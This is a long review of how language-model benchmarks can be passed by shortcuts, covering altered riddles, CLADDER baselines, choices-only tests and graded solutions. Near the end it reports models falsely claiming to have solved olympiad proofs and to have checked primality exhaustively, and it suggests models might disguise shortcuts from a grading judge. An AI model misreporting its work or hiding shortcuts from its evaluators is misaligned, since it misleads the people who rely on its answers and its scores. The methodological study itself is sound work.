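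The models got 84.9% of the riddles and 50.7% of the altered versions right, while people got 50.5% and 80.5%. The comparison on the genuine riddles isn't quite fair, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, while the models had probably read many of the riddles before. The result on the altered versions is more useful, because it shows that most people could understand the questions.

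Fascendini and colleagues report that 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they sorted the reasoning into two types, inventive and literal, and a literal reading of an easy question rarely gives a wrong answer. Most errors were therefore bound to be inventive. A stricter test would be to count how many wrong answers matched the original riddle's answer.

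A test of memory provides better evidence. Each model received the first 40% of a riddle and had to continue it word for word. The more accurately a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A general lack of ability would not easily explain this pattern.

However, memorizing a riddle doesn't always lead to the error. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each reproduce 43% of the riddles almost perfectly. On the altered versions, Claude's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 34.6%, but Gemini's fell only from 96.0% to 86.0%. Gemini's answers evidently took the change into account much more often.

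None of the nine models used extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The models might have answered many of the altered riddles correctly if they had worked through them first. A question that ends "How is this possible?" also leads readers to look for a trick, so some errors may reflect a reasonable guess about what the questioner wanted.

### Nested sentences

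General knowledge, like memory of a particular text, can lead a model to make predictable errors. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) found this in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, using sentences that contain other clauses. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", both grammar and general knowledge suggest that the dog did the chasing. They conflict in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", where the waiter delivered the mail but a model that relies on what usually happens would choose the mailman.

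The researchers wrote 360 sentences with one to six nested clauses, half of them plausible and half implausible, and asked 9,720 questions about them. Without extended reasoning, three models did about equally well on both kinds at the first two levels. From the third level on, they did worse on the implausible sentences, and the gap exceeded nine points at the sixth. If the models had only been losing track of the grammar, we would expect their scores on both kinds to fall together.

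Models did better on plausible sentences than on implausible ones when asked who did what, but worse when asked about the consequences of someone's involvement. They answered 14.8% of the consequence questions correctly for plausible sentences and 20.4% for implausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the models relied on familiar associations rather than the events in the sentence.

Extended reasoning made a large difference. The table shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on sentences with six nested clauses.

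| Questions | Plausible, without reasoning | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, without reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80.9% | 94.6% | 43.0% | 91.9% |
| Medium | 55.7% | 84.1% | 57.4% | 71.0% |
| Hard | 18.0% | 58.8% | 15.6% | 60.8% |

Claude was therefore able to answer many of the questions it failed without reasoning. Reasoning also nearly removed the gap between plausible and implausible sentences on the easy questions, but a 13-point gap appeared on the medium questions, where there had been almost none. The benefit also varied by model, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek gaining more on the plausible sentences.

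Low scores on the hard questions may partly reflect unclear wording. Even with a single nested clause, Claude without reasoning got 99.2% of the easy questions right and only 44.5% of the hard ones. One hard question asks for the consequence of the dog's involvement in "The dog that the mailman startled barked", and the expected answer is "none". A reader could understand the sentence without guessing that answer.

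Madhusudan and colleagues also tested 24 people, who showed no consistent advantage on plausible sentences. But each result comes from only 18 answers, which is too few to tell whether people and models differ. Counting how often the models' wrong answers were the sensible-sounding ones would provide stronger evidence than accuracy alone.

### "None of the others"

Multiple-choice tests allow a simpler intervention. In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. A model that works out the answer will notice that it's missing, while a model that relies on recognizing the answer from memory will probably choose whichever wrong option looks most familiar.

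Accuracy fell for all 16 models, by 10% to 93%, and several large models ended up below chance. Models trained in reasoning had smaller drops. *None of the Others* (2025) uses the same technique. In its table, weaker models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo have mostly negative scores, while o3-mini and GPT-4o are near the top.

When "none of the others" replaces the correct option, a score below chance doesn't prove that a model was relying on memory, because the model might just avoid that phrase. A model that never chose it would score zero, whatever it knew. To check for this bias, researchers could replace a wrong option with the same phrase on other items. A model that avoids the phrase would rarely choose it on either kind of item, but a model that depends on recognizing answers would do well as long as the correct option was still there.

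The change can also make a question harder. If an exam asks for the best of four imperfect answers, removing the best one doesn't clearly make the other three wrong. Memorization of the test explains only part of the drop. Sánchez Salido and colleagues found that before the change, models scored slightly higher on a private set of questions than on a public one, though their scores fell more on the public set after it.

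### GSM-Symbolic

A wrong answer that a shortcut would predict is good evidence of that shortcut only if the answer really is wrong. A drop in scores also needs to be larger than chance would produce before it counts as evidence. Critics of GSM-Symbolic, a widely cited test from Apple, questioned its results on both grounds.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. The researchers suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data, not reasoning logically.

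Mirzadeh and colleagues then added irrelevant remarks to the questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190. A model that turns every number into a calculation would subtract five and answer 185, as both o1-mini and Llama3-8B did. With such remarks added, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%. The researchers gave several examples of this kind of error but did not report how many errors followed the pattern.

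The statistical objection concerns the first result, for which Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the 100 original questions as exact. Ivanova and colleagues argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that a score on 100 questions is partly luck. For example, Gemma2-27b-it's score dropped from 92.0% to 88.3%, but the margin of error on the first figure is about five points. Mirzadeh and colleagues later acknowledged that their results would not be statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions.

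Chance could still explain why so many models dropped, because they all answered the same questions. If the originals happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, nearly every model would do worse. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found that the new versions tended to have larger numbers, which made them harder. When they retested 20 of the open models, only eight had a statistically significant drop, and accounting for the larger numbers removed the significance in half of those cases.

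Eight is still more than the one in 20 we would expect by chance at their threshold, so some of the drops were probably real, but their causes seem to have differed. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a program and a computer did the arithmetic. Gemma-2b's drop disappeared when the worked examples listed the known quantities before solving the problem. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than memorized patterns for the drops in gemma-2-9b and Mathstral.

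Chance can't explain a drop of more than 30 points from irrelevant remarks, but ambiguous wording might. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a rerun with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o. Apple hadn't released its questions with irrelevant remarks, so the rerun used 945 new ones that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote. Scores fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether the remarks were truly irrelevant and kept only 117 of the questions. On these, scores fell by no more than two points.

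One rejected remark was that reviewers had reclassified three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers. A careful reader might well adjust the total, so a "wrong" answer that makes this adjustment isn't evidence of a shortcut. GPT-4o also had almost no drop on the 117 questions, which suggests that the choice of questions mattered more than two years of progress.

However, if language models tend to treat irrelevant remarks as relevant, GPT-5.5 may have rejected the questions that expose this tendency. A second model kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the drops were still too small to distinguish from zero, but that model could share the tendency. People would be better judges. Most would probably agree that a small kiwi is still a kiwi, so ambiguity doesn't explain every error in the original study.

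### Alice's brother

The Alice in Wonderland problems are less open to these objections. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used a question they had first published in 2024. It gives the number of brothers and sisters Alice has, then asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is also his sister. A model that copies the number of sisters from the question would always be one short.

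Many models scored close to zero, although they could answer similar questions, such as how many girls there were in total. Their answers often clustered on particular wrong numbers, so taking the most common of several answers wouldn't have helped. GPT-4 was right almost every time with one choice of numbers and almost never with another. The researchers ran at least 30 trials for each version and prompt, so differences that large can't be due to chance.

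The question assumes that all the children have the same parents, but this assumption doesn't change with the numbers, so it can't explain why a model succeeds with some numbers and fails with others. The researchers also wrote a version about friends, with an extra statement to remove any ambiguity, and the large differences remained.

OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on the friends version and two harder ones, and their scores changed little when the numbers in the question changed. DeepSeek-R1 scored 58.8% on the friends version, and its results still varied widely with the numbers. Later success on the original question is harder to interpret, because models may have seen it in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the question became public, answered it almost perfectly but did badly on an unpublished version with both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues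 produced the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B by training it on the original question.

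## Can the questions be answered without doing the task?

Random guessing, the usual baseline for yes/no questions, scores about 50%, but a program can sometimes score higher without doing the task. In one of the ten data sets examined in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak et al., 2018), the same answer was correct 85% of the time, so a program that always gave it would score 85%. A program that picks up patterns in the wording may score even higher.

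On CLADDER, a test of yes/no questions about cause and effect, a random forest that Clarke and colleagues trained on surface features of the questions scored 87%. GPT-4o scored 70.6%, which is 20 points above chance but isn't evidence of even a partial grasp of causation, because the random forest scored higher using surface features. GPT-4o's score isn't evidence that it can't reason about causes either, because a model can score below a shortcut baseline without using the shortcut.

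Researchers have two main ways to find out how much of a test a model could pass without the intended ability. They can train a simple classifier on features that shouldn't determine the answer, such as a question's length, or they can delete information that a proper solution needs and see how far a model's score falls.

### The patterns in CLADDER

CLADDER, released in 2023, is a program that generates new questions, so models can't simply memorize a fixed list. It picks a story, a causal graph (a diagram of which variables affect which), a type of question and some probabilities. Then it writes the question in English and computes the answer. Clarke and colleagues used it to generate 9,866 questions of ten types.

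Many of the questions about treatment effects give the probability of an outcome without a treatment, then the probability with it, and ask whether the treatment would increase the chance of the outcome. A model can almost always answer correctly without using the causal graph, by saying "yes" if the second number is larger and reversing the answer if the question says "decrease". Some of these questions list as many as seven probabilities, but comparing the first two is still nearly always enough.

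Another type of question concerns two unrelated causes of the same effect. For example, talent and good looks might each help an actor become famous, so the two are correlated among famous actors. The correct answer is always "no" if the question asks whether one affects the other, and always "yes" if it asks whether one has no effect on the other. CLADDER includes the size of the correlation in the question, but the answer does not depend on it.

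The random forest's features included the first, second and last probabilities, which of them was larger, and whether the question contained phrases such as "more likely". Clarke and colleagues trained it on nine-tenths of the questions and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times. It scored 100% on the questions about two causes and 97% on those about average treatment effects.

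Language models can learn these patterns too. Clarke and colleagues trained four open models that had probably not seen CLADDER before. Before training, the models scored between 52.1% and 63.9%. The audit describes these scores as close to chance, but 63.9% on nearly 10,000 questions is well above it. All four models exceeded 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000. They trained on CLADDER's published questions and were tested on newly generated ones, so generating new questions doesn't protect the test from a model that has seen old ones.

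The four models improved at about the same rate, although the largest was about ten times the size of the smallest. Clarke and colleagues see this as a sign of superficial learning. Training can also bring out an ability that a model already has, so the improvement alone doesn't show what the models learned.

### When the simple rule is correct

Comparing two probabilities is sometimes exactly the right way to answer a causal question, as when a coin flip decides who gets a drug. The comparison can mislead when something else influences both who gets the drug and who recovers. Suppose half the patients have a mild illness, half have a severe one, and doctors give the drug mostly to the severe cases:

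| Patients | Share given the drug | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Severe illness | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Everyone | 50% | 58% | 72% |

The drug raises the chance of recovery by ten points in both groups, but comparing 58% with 72% suggests that it does harm. Only questions like this, where the simple comparison gives the wrong answer, can distinguish a model that uses the causal graph from one that doesn't. Evidently, very few of CLADDER's treatment questions are like this.

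Before any training on CLADDER, the open models answered 80% to 97% of the questions about average treatment effects correctly, so they didn't need CLADDER to learn the comparison. They may have understood why the comparison was appropriate, or compared the numbers because no other approach was obvious.

Some of the forest's features are also less superficial than the name implies. The overall probability of an outcome is calculated by multiplying the given probabilities in pairs and adding the products, and several of these products were among the forest's inputs. Its score of 87% shows that most of the questions don't require the causal graph, but part of that score comes from pieces of the correct calculation.

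### Deleting what the answer depends on

Clarke and colleagues next removed the causal graph and the background conditions from the questions, first separately and then together. In principle, these questions no longer had a definite answer, but five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

A person who understood causation might not lose much without the graph either. Everyday stories suggest which variable affects which, and the numbers in a question make the calculation easier to guess. Someone who sees recovery rates for mild and severe cases, and the share of patients in each group, can guess that the groups matter. The small losses show that the models could do nearly as well without the graph, but they don't show that the models ignored it when it was there.

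The audit then removed the first probability, the second, or all of them. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues expected a drop to 50%, because no one could calculate the answer from what remained.

But a 50% baseline is too low when only one number is missing. Suppose a question asks which of two probabilities is larger but shows only one, 80%. The sensible guess is that the missing one is smaller. If the missing number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the better guess is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), where x is the number shown. If x is distributed the same way, the average accuracy is 75%.

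Some questions can be answered without the probabilities. The 432 questions about two causes can be answered from their wording, and the 960 deterministic counterfactuals concern fixed links between events. A model that got all of these right and guessed on the rest would score 57%. The models scored higher than that when all the numbers were missing, so they must have used other clues.

The stories are probably one source of clues to the answers. In CLADDER's easy version, the causes in everyday stories affect outcomes in consistent directions, so knowing the story is often enough to predict the answer. The hard version reverses those directions. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.2% on the easy version and 94.5% on the hard one, so it can't have been relying on the usual directions when it answered complete questions. A model may still rely on the story when the numbers are missing, even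 if it uses them when they are given.

In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues point out that deletion tests give a model questions unlike those it normally receives, so its responses may be weak evidence of how it handles complete questions. They instead replaced part of each item with the corresponding part of another, which nearly always changed the correct answer, and counted how often the model changed its answer too. Reliance on shortcuts varied by data set. For CLADDER, a similar test would swap in a causal graph that reverses the correct answer.

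### Had the models learned CLADDER's patterns?

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the leading models most likely learned CLADDER's patterns from published examples. More than 20 other evaluations have used its data, and many public repositories hold copies. The audit also cites a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLADDER-style text without being asked for it. The models have therefore probably seen the examples, but nobody outside the companies can check the training data.

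The scores by question type only partly fit this explanation. On questions about a treatment's effect on those who received it, the forest scored 99.0%, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all with reasoning, scored between 88.3% and 88.6%, so each must have disagreed with the forest on at least a tenth of them. On the questions about two causes, where the wording alone gives the answer, GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored 58.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 69.7%. A model that had learned CLADDER's patterns should have scored highest on these questions.

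Reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's overall score from 81.4% to 94.7%. We expect a memorized word pattern to work about as well without reasoning, although a model could use reasoning to apply a crude rule more carefully.

Deleting single tokens provides stronger evidence for the audit's view. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but almost never after the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8% of the time. A sound method wouldn't depend on such details. But GPT-5.2 scored 74.9% on this type of question without reasoning and 99.1% with it, so the fragility may mostly affect answers given without reasoning.

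According to Clarke and colleagues, an earlier study had found CLADDER to be among the least exploitable of 19 benchmarks. In that study, *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on simple text features from each benchmark, mainly counts of words and word pairs. They measured success with Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for chance in the same way as the guessing formula, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nine benchmarks exceeded their threshold of 0.2, which is equivalent to 60% accuracy on a balanced yes/no test.

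The two results are probably compatible. The classifiers in the earlier study gave each word or pair of words a weight and added the weights. Swapping the two probabilities in a treatment question reverses the correct answer but leaves the words and most of the pairs unchanged. Such a classifier can barely tell the two versions apart, whereas the forest had a feature for which number was larger. A low shortcut baseline therefore rules out only the shortcuts that the chosen classifier can represent.

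### From missing premises to missing questions

Tests that remove part of the input became prominent in language research in 2018. In natural language inference, the task that HANS tests, a model must decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. Poliak and colleagues trained a classifier that was given only the hypothesis. On six of ten data sets, it was more accurate than always choosing the most common answer. On SNLI, the best-known of the ten, its accuracy was 69%, compared with 34% for the most common answer.

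The clues came from how people wrote the sentences. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that paid writers often used words such as "nobody" to produce a contradiction. "Cat" was another sign of contradiction, probably because many premises described photographs of dogs. One of the best models of the time scored 93.4% on the items that a hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the others.

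Gururangan and colleagues concluded that models relied heavily on these clues. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested that conclusion in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose items that a classifier could answer without the context or from simple word patterns, then edited the context so that the correct answer changed. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would have given the same answer as before. On the SNLI items, the model they tested got 76% to 90% right for five of the six kinds of change, and 42% for the sixth. So it mostly used the context, even though it could have learned to rely on clues in its training data instead.

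Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness, because the options can hint at the answer. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) describes how a model might pick the only even number when the other three options are odd. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that even a small, older type of model, trained on the options alone, did well on parts of some popular benchmarks.

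Working out an answer from the options alone can also take real knowledge. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks, and all 12 models beat chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Some of the reasoning was shallow, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to infer the question.

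When the models guessed an ARC question and then chose the right option, their guess matched the real question in 83% of cases, compared with only 9% when they chose a wrong option. Balepur and colleagues argue that a model that reconstructs a question and then solves it has used at least the knowledge the test was meant to measure. They couldn't rule out that the models had seen the questions before, though none of the guesses matched the original word for word.

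Changing the answer options can expose a shallow strategy. One item asked what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine without seeing the question because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

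Even a model that can answer from the options alone may not do so when it is also given the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built pairs of questions with the same two options but different correct answers, so the options alone didn't help. Twelve models ranked almost the same on these questions as on the original tests, so no model owed its rank mainly to using the options more than the others did. The rankings can't rule out a shortcut that all 12 used about equally, because removing it wouldn't have changed their order.

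### BenchMarker

*BenchMarker*, a toolkit for finding faults in multiple-choice benchmarks, tests whether models rely on shallow clues or reconstruct the question (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026). Three models try to answer from the options alone and to guess the question. BenchMarker flags a shortcut only if they choose correctly and their guess doesn't match the real question.

Suppose a model sees only the answer options, which are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. The model might choose the soda can because that is the only drink, which BenchMarker would flag. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, which BenchMarker would accept.

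The second condition greatly reduces the number of questions flagged. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the questions from the options alone, but BenchMarker flagged only 6% as having shortcuts. Across 12 benchmarks, removing the flagged questions didn't change the ranking of ten models.

The 6% may be too low. BenchMarker also found that 47% of the TruthfulQA questions it checked appeared online. A model that recognized the options could recall the question instead of inferring it. BenchMarker checks for online copies separately, but its shortcut test would still count the recalled question as a successful inference. Testing with questions that no model could have seen would give a fairer figure.

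### Leaving out the picture

Researchers use the same method for questions about images by removing the image. If a model still answers correctly, they need to find out whether its success comes from general knowledge, patterns in the test or luck.

In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguished answers based on what a model already knows from answers based on patterns in the test. They measured how well a language model answered from the text alone, then trained it on four-fifths of the test's questions and answers and measured it on the remaining fifth. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, training added 17.9 points, partly because the answer to more than half of the counting questions was "2". On MMMU, a test of academic knowledge, training added nothing on the main measure. GPT-4o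 could still answer 52.3% of the MMMU multiple-choice questions without the images, probably mostly from what it already knew.

Lucky guesses tend to be less consistent than a reliable shortcut, which would work on the same tasks in every attempt. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of 522 visual tasks, a model scored 6.6% without the images and 53.6% with them. Without images, it passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only four every time, so most of these successes were probably guesses on questions with two possible answers.

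*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that for 46% of the questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. Some of these answers could be lucky guesses. If five models guessed at random and independently, at least one would be right on about 97% of yes/no questions and 76% of questions with four options. The 46% therefore can't be read as the share of questions with a shortcut.

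### Reporting a score against two floors

A useful report gives the chance level and a shortcut baseline beside the model's score, even when the score is low. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) does this for a visual test on which people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% at its highest reasoning effort. Without the images it scored 2.4%, but that run used no reasoning effort. It also scored 2.4% with the images and no reasoning effort, so the images helped only when the model reasoned about them. A fairer baseline would have used the highest effort without the images.

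When a model scores above the shortcut baseline, a simple formula shows how much it must have done that the baseline couldn't. Let a be the model's accuracy and b the baseline's, on the same items. Even if the model got right every item that the baseline got right, it must also have got right at least this share of the items the baseline missed:

(a − b) / (1 − b)

This resembles the guessing formula, but it gives a minimum instead of an estimate. The table applies it to CLADDER, where chance accuracy is 50% and the forest's accuracy was 86.8% before rounding.

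| Model | Accuracy | Points above chance | Points above or below the forest | Minimum right among the forest's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.6% | 20.6 | −16.2 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 31.4 | −5.4 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 91.7% | 41.7 | 4.9 | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 44.7 | 7.9 | 60% |

The minimum can be far below the true figure. With the individual answers, a more informative approach is to report the model's accuracy separately on the items the baseline got right and those it missed, as Gururangan and colleagues did. The items the baseline missed may include more with faulty answer keys, so a low score on them needs checking.

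The forest baseline also had the advantage of learning from thousands of correct CLADDER answers, which a model may lack. The patterns it learned can't explain the score of a model that has never seen CLADDER, so chance is the more relevant comparison for that model. The forest is the safer comparison if the model may have seen CLADDER.

Both floors are more informative when calculated for each type of question than for the whole test. GPT-5.5 with reasoning beat the forest by 7.9 points overall, but more than half of that lead came from the deterministic counterfactuals, which make up a tenth of the questions. On questions about a treatment's effect on those who received it, the model scored 38.6 points above chance but 10.4 points below the forest.

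## Does the model's working show how it reached its answer?

A shortcut baseline doesn't show whether a particular model used the shortcut. Most models now write out their working, so that is the obvious place to look.

Suppose a question asks for the largest number C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. One model tries a = b = 1, which gives 2 ≥ C, tries a few more pairs and answers 2. Another model writes that a + b − 2√(ab) = (√a − √b)², which is never negative and is zero when a = b, so C is 2. A grader that compares only final answers gives both models full marks, but the first has shown only that C can't be more than 2.

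### Shortcuts become more common on harder problems

Ren and colleagues measured how often models take shortcuts at three levels of difficulty, using a panel of language models to judge the written solutions. Counting both right and wrong solutions, the panel flagged 2.2% for textbook problems, 28.3% at olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Among correct answers to the harder problems, the share flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

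Part of the rise comes from the choice of models. Only leading models were given the textbook problems, while the harder ones were also given to weaker models such as GPT-4.1. When Ren and colleagues kept only the strongest current version in each model family, the shares still rose steeply, from 2.2% to 16.1% to 26.3%.

Shortcuts can therefore hide inability on the hardest items of a difficulty ladder, as can a surface cue that becomes more reliable on harder items. If a model soundly solves 90% of the easiest items but only 30% of the hardest, and shortcuts give it correct answers to another 25% of the hardest, its score falls only to 55%.

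The form of the answer also seems to matter. The panel flagged 42% of solutions to the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but only 16% of solutions to PHYBench, a set of hard physics problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that a whole number or the name of a compound is easier to guess and check than a formula, though they haven't tested this directly.

### Which shortcuts are illegitimate?

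By Ren and colleagues' definition, a correct answer counts as a shortcut if the solution replaces an essential step with something other than the reasoning the problem is meant to test. They ask three things about a suspicious solution:

- Does the shortcut replace a step that is central to the problem?
- Does it bypass the ability being tested, or is it just an unusual way of using that ability?
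- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that one candidate fits?

One problem was to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. A model recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it fits and stopped. It never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so it hadn't ruled them out. In a similar problem, another model first derived an equation that any answer had to satisfy, then tried iron as a candidate. It then used the equation to exclude the alternatives, and Ren and colleagues accepted that solution.

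Ren and colleagues' main example from mathematics is less convincing. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is that number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, looked for primes nearby and multiplied runs of six until one matched. They call this a shortcut because the model searched instead of using number theory, and they say the check shows only that the candidate fits. But every whole number has just one prime factorization, so finding six primes with the right product proves the answer. The search is a shortcut only if the problem was meant to test more than finding the primes, which we can't tell from the solution.

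### Crediting only sound answers

Ren and colleagues also calculated an adjusted accuracy, which counts an answer only if it is correct and the panel didn't flag it:

adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers flagged)

| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
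| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The adjustment moves GPT-5.5 from first place to behind both Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But each model answered only about 320 problems, so chance could easily explain both GPT-5.5's original lead of 1.2 points and its new deficit of 3.7 points to Kimi K3. Kimi K3 also gave no response to 7.2% of the problems. The new order is weak evidence about which model reasons better, but the adjustments are large enough to show that shortcuts can easily decide a close ranking.

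The strictest instruction against shortcuts lowered accuracy in mathematics, as it did across the mix of subjects. Ren and colleagues report in their introduction that, on a hard set of mathematics problems, it cut accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3% and soundly derived answers from 41.2% to 35.2%. Shortcuts therefore accounted for 7.3 of the 13.3 points lost, and sound solutions for the other 6.0. In their detailed table for mathematics, however, accuracy fell from 52.8% to 44.0% and sound answers from 41.8% to 40.6%, so very few sound answers were lost. In both versions, shortcuts accounted for about ten points of accuracy without the instruction.

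### How reliable is the judge?

To test the panel, Ren and colleagues had experts with PhDs label 300 anonymized solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, one expert per solution. The experts found shortcuts in 35.2% of them. The sample deliberately included many solutions that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so this figure isn't an estimate of how common shortcuts are.

The panel agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time. A judge that called every solution clean would have agreed with them 64.8% of the time, so the panel's advantage was modest. The panel did best in mathematics, with 79.6% agreement compared with 54.1% for that judge. In chemistry, it did slightly worse than the judge, with 64.9% compared with 67.0%.

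The panel found 61% of the shortcuts that the experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore treat their shortcut rates as lower bounds, which is plausible for the stronger models. In a test of the earlier version of the judge, the experts confirmed 62.6% of its flags and found shortcuts in 20.7% of the solutions it had passed. If the same proportions held for the panel, it would underestimate a model's shortcut rate when it flagged less than about 36% of the solutions and overestimate the rate when it flagged more, so GPT-4.1's overall rate of 60.4% could be an overestimate.

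The judge is also easy to fool with text that looks like a derivation. One model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The number was 23² × 1867, so testing the first nine primes would have revealed a factor. The earlier judge accepted the claim, but the expert did the arithmetic and caught the error. An instruction against shortcuts might therefore lead a model to disguise them, which would lower the measured rate even if the model used just as many.

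Checking individual steps for mistakes is a poor way to detect shortcuts, because a model can search for an answer without making any. When Ren and colleagues ran a step-by-step checker on solutions with correct answers, it flagged 53.0% of the clean solutions and passed 14.7% of the shortcuts.

### When a shortcut is the skill

Some tests are designed to reward shortcuts. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,800 multiple-choice arithmetic items to test whether models notice an easy route, such as calculating 98 × 34 as 100 × 34 minus 2 × 34. Each item with an easy route has a matched control item whose numbers don't allow one.

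The five models tested were small or old, and the strongest was GPT-4.1 mini. When told to work step by step, they used an available shortcut on only 20–39% of items with four-digit numbers. When told to use easy calculations and number sense, they used it on 68–86%. On eight-digit items with a shortcut, the second prompt raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy by 15 points. The two smallest models gained nothing or got worse, so a prompt that brings out an ability in one model can hurt another.

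Better use of shortcuts may not explain all of GPT-4.1 mini's gain. Across all number lengths, it gained about nine points both on items with a shortcut and on control items without one. Long calculations use many tokens, so writing shorter answers may have helped it finish within the limit of 512 tokens per answer.

Zhuang and colleagues also asked the models whether particular problems had a faster route. GPT-4o mini always answered "yes", just as it gave the same answer throughout parts of CounterBench. It scored 66% because "yes" was correct for about two-thirds of the questions. The answer key is debatable, because one of the benchmark's control items is 47 × 40, which many people would do in their heads by working out 47 × 4 and adding a zero.

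### Grading whole proofs

A model can't get full marks on a proof problem by guessing a number. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 reasoning models on the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each model tried every problem four times, and experts with olympiad experience graded the proofs, with 42 points available across the six problems. The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points, or 30%. Seven of the 11 scored below 5%, although leading models were matching top human contestants in competitions that ask only for numerical answers.

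Some of the failures look like habits learned from problems with numerical answers. Models often noticed a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held, which is a reasonable way to find a number but doesn't prove the pattern. On one problem, QwQ correctly found that all even numbers met the conditions, then gave "2" as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed answer.

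The models also claimed to have solved almost every problem. Petrov and colleagues mention only two exceptions, both attempts by o3. Human contestants usually know when they haven't found a proof, but a model's claim to have solved a problem was almost no evidence that it had.

Language models also could not reliably grade the proofs. The experts gave o3-mini's proofs an average of 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave them 19.5. Grading has since improved, but Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* that checking proofs still depends mainly on experts. Their system reduced grading error by 14% compared with the best earlier one.

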